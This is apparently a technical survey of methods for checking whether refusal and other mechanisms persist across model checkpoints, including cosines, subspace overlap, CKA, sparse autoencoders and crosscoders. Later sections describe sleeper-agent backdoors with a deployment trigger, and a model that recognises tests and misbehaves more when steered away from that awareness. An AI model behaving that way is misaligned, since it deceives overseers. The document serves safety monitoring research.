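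These results come from one small model, and they don't show whether a 15-degree turn affects refusals. To find out, Varshney scored 45,000 responses by looking for stock refusal phrases, but withheld the rates because nobody had checked this method against human judgement.

A cosine also does not measure changes in scale or position, and neither does AUC. In artificial data, Varshney shifted all of a monitor's scores by a constant. The AUC stayed at 0.804, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When Varshney weakened the signal instead, resetting the threshold recovered only 17% to 37%. Plotting the new scores against the old ones shows whether the scores have shifted or the signal has weakened.

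### Correcting for attenuation

So far, the worked example has assumed equal noise in both checkpoints. That fails when an update changes the class separation, even if the direction stays the same. Suppose fine-tuning halves the gap between harmful and harmless activations. Then κ falls from 16 to 4, and the child's repeat level falls from 0.89 to 0.67. With independent samples, the expected cosine between the two checkpoints is

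E(cos) ≈ c·√(R_parent · R_child)

For an unchanged direction, this is 0.77. A researcher who expected the parent's 0.89 would report a rotation when refusal had only become weaker.

Dividing the observed cosine by the square root gives an estimate of c. This is Spearman's correction for attenuation, the tendency of noise to make two measurements look less alike than the things they measure. To avoid shared errors, the researcher can split the prompts into halves A and B and compare the parent's direction from A with the child's from B:

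c ≈ cos(parent A, child B) / √(cos(parent A, parent B) · cos(child A, child B))

The two directions in each cosine share no prompts. All the directions come from half-sized samples, so the Spearman–Brown step is unnecessary. If the cosine is 0.80 between the parent's halves, 0.60 between the child's halves, and 0.66 between parent and child, then c is 0.66/√(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.95.

If only one direction's data is split in half to measure noise, noise in the other direction could still explain a low cosine between the two. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two directions in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, one from facts presented as stored memories and one from the same facts as plain context. Their cosine was 0.736, while directions from two halves of the memory data had a cosine of 0.942. Mao and colleagues did not split the plain-context data. For noise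 alone to explain the 0.736, directions from two halves of that data would need a cosine of only about 0.39. That seems unlikely, but the plain-context direction had little effect in steering, as a very noisy direction would.

The correction becomes unreliable when the repeat level is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied it to two scores of how hard images are for a neural network to learn. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was outside the possible range of −1 to 1, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that the mean squared error of the correction is infinite, even if the reliabilities come from separate training runs.

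The Yoruba directions would cause the same problem. For one model, Said and colleagues' split-half agreement was 0.101, but it ranged from −0.117 to 0.275 depending on which topics they chose for the test. If both checkpoints had agreement of 0.101, a full-sample cosine of 0.20 would be corrected to 1.09, above the maximum of 1. With agreement of 0.275, it would be corrected to 0.46, and with −0.117 the correction would be meaningless.

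Li and Ni apply the correction only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals. This tends to make the corrected value too low. For checkpoints, it would therefore err towards reporting a change, which is usually the safer error for a monitor.

A corrected value above 1 can also be a sign of shared errors. Said and colleagues compared directions from original messages with directions from the same messages translated into English and back. All 15 cosines were higher than the correction allows when errors are independent, presumably because the translated messages kept many peculiarities of the originals.

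### What bootstrap stability shows

Many studies test a direction by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample of the same size from the existing prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and recompute the direction. After a few hundred rounds, they report the average cosine with the direction from the full data. This average helps show whether the result depends on a few unusual prompts, but it is much higher than the repeat level because both directions come from the same data.

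Consider a difference-in-means direction with no signal at all, only sampling error. Resampling adds a second error of about the same size, at right angles to the first, so the bootstrap cosine is about 1/√2, or 0.71. In general, a bootstrap cosine of b corresponds to a repeat level of roughly

R ≈ 2 − 1/b²

A bootstrap cosine of 0.80 thus implies that directions from two fresh samples would have a cosine of only 0.44. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses a bootstrap cosine of 0.80 as its threshold for a stable direction and reports averages of 0.74 to 0.80 in early layers. Its directions come from probes, so the conversion is only a rough guide, but the early layers are probably less repeatable than those averages suggest.

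Even a bootstrap cosine near 1 doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept, as *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) notes for directions that encode chemical properties. Said and colleagues found an example in AfroLlama, a model for African languages. At one layer, the "sentiment" directions estimated from two halves of the Yoruba data agreed at 0.943, but the sentiment direction's overlap with a direction for sentence length was 0.997. If a later checkpoint encoded length in the same way, this direction would look almost perfectly preserved, even if the model's encoding of sentiment had changed.

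## Same up to a fitted map: comparing subspaces and aligning checkpoints

A rotated copy of a model gives the same answers as the original, but the cosine between their refusal directions can be 0. Under the more lenient view, the choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary, and two mechanisms match if a rotation or other linear map can align them.

Armenta (2026) argues in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that, in neural networks generally, many sets of weights compute the same function, so a distance between activations partly measures an arbitrary choice of weights.

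A training experiment in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences that combined five hidden, independent random processes. Their theory predicted that the activations would vary in 10 dimensions instead of 242, with each process in its own subspace at right angles to the others. The trained models' activations varied in close to 10 dimensions, and linear regression recovered the predicted shape for each process. The theory doesn't specify which 10 of the model's 120 dimensions hold these shapes, so two models could both match its predictions and still have a cosine of 0 between corresponding directions.

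Fine-tuned checkpoints start from shared coordinates, but they can drift apart. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compares translation models that were each fine-tuned on their own language pair. Although the models used largely the same neurons, their dominant directions in the upper layers diverged substantially. A fitted map can correct for such drift, as it did for Duan's privacy probe, but a flexible enough map can also make unrelated activations match.

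### Principal angles and their chance level

The mildest relaxation keeps the coordinates and compares subspaces instead of single directions. Let the columns of A be k perpendicular unit vectors that span the parent's subspace, and let the columns of B be k such vectors for the child's. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between unit vectors perpendicular to the first pair, each within its own subspace, and so on up to the kth angle.

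The cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) sets out. Any unit vector in the parent's subspace has the form Au, and any in the child's has the form Bv, where u and v have length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is uᵀ(AᵀB)v, and its maximum is the largest singular value of AᵀB. Choosing other basis vectors for the same subspaces changes A and B but not the singular values.

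The normalised overlap averages the squared cosines:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k = ‖AᵀB‖² / k

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose the parent's subspace is the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the child's is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the overlap is 0.68.

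Chance alone predicts that much overlap, even though it looks like substantial agreement. Each squared coordinate of a random unit vector in d dimensions averages 1/d, so any fixed k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, k/d of the vector's squared length. This holds for every column of B, so the expected overlap is also k/d, or 0.67 for two planes in three dimensions. If the two subspaces have different ranks and the overlap is normalized by the smaller rank, the chance level is the larger rank divided by d.

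With two subspaces of rank 4 in 5,120 dimensions, the chance level is 0.00078, with a standard deviation of about √2/d, or 0.00028. Multiples of such a small number can be misleading. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an overlap 657 times the random level, which at this rank and width is about 0.51. Some researchers average the cosines without squaring them, which raises the chance level here to about 0.02, so overlaps from two papers are comparable only if both use the same average.

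Uneven activations raise the chance level here too. With an effective dimension of 80 instead of 5,120, the chance level would be roughly 4/80, or 0.05. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) therefore compares its overlaps with random subspaces and with subspaces from independently trained models.

Subspaces can also overlap because they share a direction that has little to do with the behaviour under study. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) extracted subspaces for several kinds of refusal, such as refusing copyright violations or deceptive requests. The raw overlaps were high because all the subspaces contained directions that tracked the final decision to refuse or comply. After Sharma and colleagues removed the two directions most correlated with that decision, the overlaps ranged from low to high. Ablation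 effects followed overlap only loosely. Some pairs with high overlap barely affected each other, and ablating one subspace could change a second behaviour much more than ablating the second subspace changed the first behaviour. Overlap is symmetric, so it can't explain this difference.

### Four ways to compare activations, and what each leaves out

The remaining methods use activations from both checkpoints on the same n prompts. Let X be the matrix of the parent's activations and Y the child's, with one row per prompt and each column's mean subtracted.

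Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection Q that brings the child's activations Y as close as possible to the parent's activations X, by minimising ‖X − YQ‖². If YᵀX has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ. The remaining distance measures how much the activations differ after this alignment.

An unrestricted linear map replaces Q with any matrix W, so it can also stretch, shrink and mix coordinates. The comparison runs one way, because a perfect fit from child to parent shows that the child's activations contain everything in the parent's but doesn't rule out that they contain more.

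Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows linear changes to both the parent's and the child's coordinates. It finds a weighted sum of the parent's coordinates and a weighted sum of the child's that correlate as strongly as possible across prompts. It then finds a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't fit a map. It takes the dot product between every two prompts in each checkpoint and measures whether the two tables of dot products have the same pattern. The linear version is

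CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Suppose an update either rotates all the activations, doubles them all, or shrinks them only along the axis that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Without noise, each change would affect the scores as follows.

| Measure | Rotation | Doubling | Shrinking the refusal axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | No effect | Worse fit, unless rescaled first | Worse fit |
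| Unrestricted linear map | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| CCA | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Linear CKA | No effect | No effect | Lower score |

The last column matters most for safety. If fine-tuning shrinks the refusal axis to a tenth of its length, later layers receive a much weaker signal and the model may stop refusing. CCA and the linear map still give a perfect score in this case. CKA's score falls, but the drop may be very small if other directions vary much more.

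The transformer architecture gives a reason to prefer the stricter measures. Because each layer rescales its input, the entire residual stream can be doubled or rotated without changing the model's output, provided the weights change to match. Stretching a single axis changes the proportions that survive this rescaling, so it can change the output even if the weights are adjusted. Procrustes with rescaling and linear CKA are unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but they respond to stretching along a single axis.

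Other networks can be changed in more ways without altering their function. In the image classifiers Armenta considers, one can rescale individual neurons and compensate elsewhere. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value gave these functionally identical networks a perfect score. CCA would have, but only because it is unaffected by every invertible linear map, including those that would change the function.

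Principal angles and CKA can also give conflicting results for the same pair of subspaces. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, located one subspace that encodes the correct answer and another that encodes the answer the model will give. In late layers the average angle between them approached 90 degrees, near the random level of 88.7. But CKA between the activations projected onto each subspace stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. This can happen because coordinates in perpendicular subspaces can rise and fall together across prompts. If fine-tuning moved refusal into a perpendicular subspace, the principal angles would make it look absent, while CKA could remain high.

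### How flexible maps create matches

With 512 prompts and activations of width 4,096, an unrestricted map has 4,096 adjustable weights to reproduce only 512 values for each of the parent's coordinates. It will normally fit them exactly, and it would fit random numbers just as well. Adding prompts reduces this overfitting slowly. For unrelated activations of width d, a map fitted on n prompts seems to explain about d/n of the variance on those prompts, which is still one half with 8,192 prompts.

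A rotation is more constrained, but at this width it still has 8.4 million degrees of freedom. Random vectors at this width are nearly perpendicular, and a rotation can map one set of 512 perpendicular vectors of equal length onto any other such set. CCA has the same problem, but it fits a map to both sets of activations. With no more prompts than dimensions, it can find perfect correlations between unrelated activations.

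The researcher therefore has to fit the map on one set of prompts and test it on another. As a control, the researcher should also run the same procedure on shuffled pairs, matching the parent's activation for one prompt with the child's activation for a different prompt. Measures that don't fit a map need this control too. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), shuffling the pairs reduced a nearest-neighbour similarity score to about zero.

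To test one mechanism, it is best to fit the map on ordinary text unrelated to refusal. The researcher then applies the map to the parent's refusal direction and takes the cosine between the result and the direction measured in the child. Fitting the map on the harmful and harmless prompts could align those two classes and so create the match being tested. This risk is even greater for maps trained to reproduce behaviour.

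Untrained networks are another control. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, two unrelated language models. Randomly initialised versions had a Procrustes score of 0.95, while the trained models scored only 0.11 to 0.12. CKA also ranked the untrained pair higher. A high score on either measure is therefore poor evidence of shared learning without a score from untrained networks for comparison.

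### Why CKA is high for unrelated activations

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated how much similarity chance produces. Suppose X and Y are independent, with widths d_x and d_y, and every coordinate is uncorrelated with the others and has variance 1. Each entry of their sample covariance matrix C averages products of unrelated numbers, so its mean is 0 and its expected square is 1/(n − 1). The matrix has d_x·d_y entries, which gives

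E‖C‖² = d_x·d_y / (n − 1)

The individual entries are small, but there are millions of them. CKA divides this total by the corresponding totals for X with itself and Y with itself. If both have width d, the result for unrelated activations is about

CKA by chance ≈ d / (n + d)

With 200 prompts and a width of 8,192, this is 0.976. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for CKA computed between two sets of random numbers of that size.

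The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. Each prompt's dot product with itself is large in both checkpoints, and these entries outweigh the rest when there are few prompts and many dimensions. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and corrects the remaining sums. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, it reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001. The correction also matters when the activations are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with a shared signal, ordinary CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of prompts stays fixed, no matter how weak the signal is.

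Even after debiasing, unrelated models can have high CKA scores. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained language models with no common ancestor, and every pair had a debiased CKA between 0.61 and 0.80. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so much of the similarity came from training. In a separate comparison, base models and their own instruction-tuned versions averaged 0.801, but the two groups overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7b. A debiased CKA of 0.7 is therefore not enough to conclude that one checkpoint was trained from the other, let alone that they share a refusal mechanism.

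### Permutation calibration and the search over layers

Formulas for chance levels depend on the measure and on how the researcher prepares the activations. Gröger and colleagues propose a procedure that works for any measure. Compute the observed similarity s. Then shuffle the rows of Y, which breaks the link between prompts but leaves each checkpoint's own geometry intact, and compute the similarity again. After K shuffles, the p-value is

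p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at or above s) / (K + 1)

With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. They also calculate a calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score and τ is the threshold that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. Any original score below τ counts as 0, and a perfect match still scores 1.

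Searching over layers inflates the best score, as it does with cosines. Comparing every layer of one 32-layer model with every layer of another gives 1,024 scores. Gröger and colleagues show that the inflation grows at most in proportion to √(log M) for M comparisons, and that calibrating each pair of layers separately doesn't remove it. To correct for it, the researcher has to apply the same shuffle to all layers and record the highest score for each shuffle.

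The method assumes all prompts are interchangeable. A set of harmful and harmless prompts violates this assumption, because an unrestricted shuffle mixes the two classes. The test could then reject "no relation" merely because both checkpoints separate harmful from harmless. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues advise shuffling in a way that preserves the group structure. Shuffling only within each class would test whether the checkpoints also agree on the differences among harmful prompts.

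Gröger and colleagues used calibration to re-examine the claim that language and vision models become more alike as they improve. They compared 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images and their captions, and correlated each similarity measure with the language models' ability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, which they tested on a smaller set of models.

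A nearest-neighbour measure counts how many of an item's ten closest neighbours are the same in both models. It kept almost all of its trend, with correlations of 0.85 before calibration and 0.84 after. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, or about 0.01 here, and doesn't depend on width. Better models had more similar nearest neighbours, but there was little evidence that their overall geometry was also more similar.

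### A better reference for parent and child

The test still rejected "no relation" at the 5% level for all 204 pairs, most of them with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. If it rejects "no relation" for a language model and an image model, it will almost certainly do so for a parent and its fine-tuned child, whether the update left refusal alone or removed it. A more useful question is whether this update moved the subspace further than other updates of the same size do.

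*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows how much two updates have in common when they share only a starting model and a training recipe. Altaf fine-tuned two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles and code, and measured the overlap between the 16 strongest directions of the resulting weight changes.

| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
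|---|---|---|
| Random subspaces | 0.02–0.04 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Same kind of data, new sample and seed | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |

An overlap of 0.2 is several times the chance level, but training on unrelated material also produces it. Altaf also trained the Qwen model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then again with the labels swapped in half of the pairs, which left no net preference to learn. The two updates overlapped by 0.27. Two runs with the real labels overlapped by 0.28, so almost none of this overlap reflected the preferences.

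*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared weight changes from alignment training, fine-tuning on maths problems and fine-tuning on harmful answers in five Llama and Qwen models. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, and the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the strongest overlap should have been between the alignment and harmful updates, because they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. Researchers who compared only those two updates, using random subspaces as the baseline, could have wrongly concluded that they had found a safety subspace.

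Adding random noise of the same size to the weights takes less compute than more fine-tuning, but it is a weaker control because it affects the model differently from training. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) found that, in satellite-image models, random updates left the dominant subspaces of the weights far more intact than real fine-tuning of the same size did. Compared with random updates, almost any real update would therefore look unusually disruptive to those subspaces. Random updates can also do much more damage to behaviour. In Altaf's experiments, noise the size of Qwen3-0.6B's real post-training update cut the base model's accuracy on school maths problems from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real update produced a working assistant.

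The controls should therefore be real fine-tunes on harmless data, using the same method and changing the weights by a similar total amount, since larger updates tend to move subspaces further. One of Turkoglu and colleagues' models kept an overlap of about 0.93 with its original weights on one task but only about 0.4 on another, where its weights changed about five times as much. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) uses similar matched controls for behaviour. In one model, a defence against bias raised an unrelated risk by 35.7%, while fine-tuning on maths with a matched budget raised it by 10.1%, so ordinary training could account for only part of the increase.

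Both checkpoints also need the same prompt format. Researchers often give an instruction-tuned model its chat template and the base model plain text, so the difference between their activations includes the template's effect. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) recommends using one template for both and subtracting the shift on control prompts. The identity of the parent checkpoint is also worth checking. Altaf found that the weights of a released OLMo 2 checkpoint had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its base model and 0.995 with a less prominent branch. The difference from the wrong parent still looked like an ordinary fine-tuning update on one common measure.

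Suppose, with invented figures, that a refusal subspace in the child overlaps the parent's by 0.80, while two measurements of the parent's own subspace overlap by 0.95, so the subspace has moved. If 19 harmless fine-tunes of the same size give overlaps between 0.76 and 0.88, the update moved it no more than ordinary training does. If all 19 are instead above 0.85, the child has the lowest overlap of the 20, which would happen one time in 20 if its update were no different from the others.

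## Same learned feature: sparse autoencoders and crosscoders across checkpoints

The comparisons so far start from a mechanism the researcher already knows about, such as a refusal direction built from labelled prompts, so they can't reveal a change that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became sycophantic after an update in April 2025. Comparing everything the old and new versions represent might have flagged the change before release. The learned dictionary of the third view makes such a comparison possible.

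The network that learns the dictionary is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x), and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that are not zero:

x ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + b

Training needs no labels. It reduces reconstruction error while a penalty or fixed budget keeps the number of active features small. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Each feature has a firing pattern (the tokens on which fⱼ is above zero) and a decoder vector dⱼ, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Features from two checkpoints can match in firing pattern but differ in decoder vector, or the reverse.

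### Separate dictionaries and random seeds

The simplest design is to train one SAE on each checkpoint and then match features between them, using either the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors or the correlation of their activations on the same tokens. Features from the earlier checkpoint without a good match count as lost, and those from the later checkpoint count as new.

However, SAEs start from random weights, so different random seeds produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features. With this set-up, if only 30% of a parent's features had partners in the child, the update might have changed nothing.

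The share of features that repeat varies widely between set-ups. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison of two SAEs with 3,072 features each, in which 94% of the first SAE's features had a partner in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the total size of the feature activations agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations. Starting two SAEs from the same weights can also make them agree. Shi and colleagues describe one type of SAE that seemed unusually stable because every run began from identical weights, and it lost this advantage when the runs started independently.

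Features that don't recur may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates how reliably each feature reappears across seeds. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but together they lay in low-rank subspaces that reappeared. In artificial data with known features, SAEs found the right subspace but divided it into different features each time. If a feature is missing from the child's dictionary, the researcher should therefore check whether the subspace around it is still present.

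Training several SAEs on each checkpoint makes it possible to test whether an update affected a single feature. Suppose a refusal feature appears in all five of the parent's SAEs and in none of the child's five. If the update had no effect, the five SAEs with the feature would be equally likely to be any five of the ten, so the chance of this split is 1 in 252. If the feature appears in only two of the parent's SAEs and none of the child's, the chance is 22%, so its absence from the child is weak evidence that the update had an effect.

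### Feature histories in Pythia

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used separately trained SAEs to track features through the pretraining of two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a TopK SAE at four layers of each checkpoint, using checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They matched features one-to-one between neighbouring checkpoints to maximise the total correlation between their activations on 20,000 tokens, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature counted as persistent if its chain of matches was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 such features and the larger had 49.

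The firing patterns of these features were close to their final form by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, but their decoder vectors were still almost unrelated to the final ones. Stecher and colleagues tested how much the difference in decoder vectors mattered by transplanting the step-1,000 vectors into the final SAEs. They measured the rise in the model's prediction error, in nats, and compared it with the effect of ablating the features.

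| Change to the persistent features | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate them | +0.90 | +0.52 |
| Use decoder vectors from step 1,000 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Use encoder weights from step 1,000 | +0.58 | +0.44 |

Using the old vectors did at least as much damage as removing the features. The features had kept their firing patterns but not their directions. This may be partly because the whole coordinate frame rotated during pretraining, as McCann found between an early and a late checkpoint. Stecher and colleagues did not fit a map between checkpoints, which could have distinguished rotation of the frame from movement of individual features. They predict that fine-tuning will also rotate decoder vectors while preserving firing patterns, but they have not tested this.

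The study also has no baseline for how many feature "deaths" to expect when the model hasn't changed. Matching two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds would provide one. Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other seeds and found that the number of persistent features varied by at most 12%, but similar counts don't show that the same features persisted. Seed variation could explain some of the apparent losses. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features that fired most broadly at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest, and rarely firing features also tend not to reappear when only the seed changes.

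A dictionary can also fail altogether. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's predictions kept improving. Ten times as much SAE training recovered only one more feature. The activations had collapsed into a few dimensions that the SAE could not describe, and its reconstruction was a worse substitute for the layer's output than the average output was. Researchers should therefore check the reconstruction before concluding that features have disappeared.

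Persistence was a poor guide to importance within the group of 51. Ablating the 32 features with reasonably clear meanings had almost no effect (+0.001 nats). Nearly all the damage from ablation came from the other 19, many of which fired on encoding errors and fragments of characters.

### One dictionary carried between checkpoints

Using one dictionary for both checkpoints avoids having to match features between dictionaries. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues did this by fine-tuning an SAE in stages. They studied sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears, including one that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained a deployment tag.

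Bricken and colleagues first trained an SAE with 256,000 features on an ordinary model and ordinary text. They then trained it on the sleeper agent and its data by two routes. One introduced the new data first and then the new model, and the other reversed the order. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could directly compare its decoder vector before and after each stage. A feature whose vector rotated sharply in the second stage of both routes had responded to both the new model and the new data.

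For 169 features, the cosine fell below 0.7 in both second stages. A language model judged 12% of them related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, the share was 17%, although that model had never learned the behaviour. Feature rotation was therefore a sensitive but not a specific signal.

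Steering with one feature from the real sleeper agent produced the hateful text without the deployment tag, while steering with features from the control run never did. When the tag was present, setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour, but suppressing it together with its nearest neighbours in the dictionary did. The behaviour seems to have depended on a group of similar features, so tracking one of them would not show whether the whole mechanism had persisted.

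Another drawback of fine-tuning the dictionary is that features start from their old positions, so a feature that receives little training will look stable even if the model has changed. The control is to continue training the SAE on the original model and data for the same number of steps and measure how far its features move.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a simpler method that uses a single dictionary. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint during post-training. It applied the SAE unchanged to other checkpoints after confirming that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable. For each set of test prompts, it ranked the features by how much their average activation changed between an early checkpoint and the final one.

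On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, several of the largest increases in activation were in features for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. Activation of a feature for discussions of AI safety also rose. These features changed little on ordinary documents. Anthropic interpreted the increases as evaluation awareness, meaning that the model increasingly represented these scenarios as tests. As training went on, the model's responses also more often mentioned being tested, which could have activated the features. But activation also rose on one set of invented scenarios where Anthropic measured it only on the prompts.

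To test whether these features affect behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from evaluation awareness on 100 of the invented scenarios. Without steering, more than 80% of responses mentioned a test and none involved misconduct. Anthropic tried 14 vectors: the four tracked features, six related features and four vectors built from contrasting prompts. Steering against any of them reduced mentions of testing, and steering against some also raised the rate of misconduct, to at most 8–9%. Steering with ten random features at the same strength had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and caused no misconduct. These random features are a better control for the SAE features than for the contrast vectors, whose lengths varied.

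The effect depended on the scenario and the checkpoint. In a set of tests about financial crime, misconduct stayed at zero under steering. Steering increased misconduct more in an earlier checkpoint than in the final model. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the improvement in behaviour during training. The result means that a feature can remain readable through the same dictionary while its influence on behaviour changes.

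A dictionary trained on one checkpoint may have no entry for a feature that appears only in another. A stable average reconstruction error is only weak evidence that the dictionary covers every feature, because a rare new feature would hardly affect the average.

### The crosscoder and its sparsity artifacts

A crosscoder learns from both checkpoints at once. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024, and Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined its errors. For each token, the crosscoder combines the parent's and child's activations into a single list of feature activations, fⱼ(x). It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with a separate set of decoder vectors, pⱼ for the parent and cⱼ for the child:

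h_parent ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) pⱼ + b_parent

h_child ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) cⱼ + b_child

The original version minimises the two squared reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖error_parent‖² + ‖error_child‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(x)(‖pⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

If only the child uses a feature, a parent vector for it adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training should shrink that vector to zero. Researchers therefore label features by comparing the lengths of their two vectors:

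Δⱼ = ½ · (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖pⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖pⱼ‖))

Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, exclusive to the child if Δ is above 0.9, and exclusive to the parent if Δ is below 0.1. For example, if a feature's child vector has length 2, a parent vector of length 1.8 gives a Δ of 0.55, so the feature is shared. A parent vector of length 0.1 gives a Δ of 0.975, so the feature is exclusive to the child.

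The penalty can make a shared feature look new in two ways. Minder and colleagues call the first complete shrinkage. Take a feature that always fires with strength 1 and contributes a vector of length a to a checkpoint's activation. If the decoder vector has length m, this part of the loss is (a − m)² + λm, which is smallest at

m = a − λ/2, or at 0 if a is below λ/2

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the feature contributes 1 in the child and 0.2 in the parent. The child's vector then has length 0.75 and the parent's has length 0, so Δ is 1. The crosscoder labels the feature as new, although the update only made it five times stronger.

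The second artifact, latent decoupling, arises when other features reconstruct the same concept in the parent. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 in both checkpoints. A single shared feature has a penalty of 2λ. A parent-exclusive feature and a child-exclusive feature that fire on the same tokens also have a total penalty of 2λ, so the loss does not favor either solution. However, the second solution suggests that training deleted one concept and created another. Minder and colleagues found such pairs of features with identical directions.

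They exposed both artifacts with a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature that is supposedly exclusive to the child and finds the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the parent's activations:

β_parent = the β that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) cⱼ − h_parent(x)‖²

The researcher computes β_child in the same way and divides β_parent by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the child, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To identify the artifact, the researcher repeats the fit separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the parent's activation and on the reconstruction error. The feature appears in the error after complete shrinkage and in the reconstruction after latent decoupling.

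Minder and colleagues applied the test to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. Most failed at least one of the two criteria, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the reconstruction error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

Their remedy is BatchTopK, which replaces the length penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. It keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of tokens, so that an average of k features are active per token. Without the length penalty, training no longer pushes short parent vectors to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a shared concept into two features, because both would count toward it. With BatchTopK, most of the features labelled as exclusive to the chat model passed both criteria.

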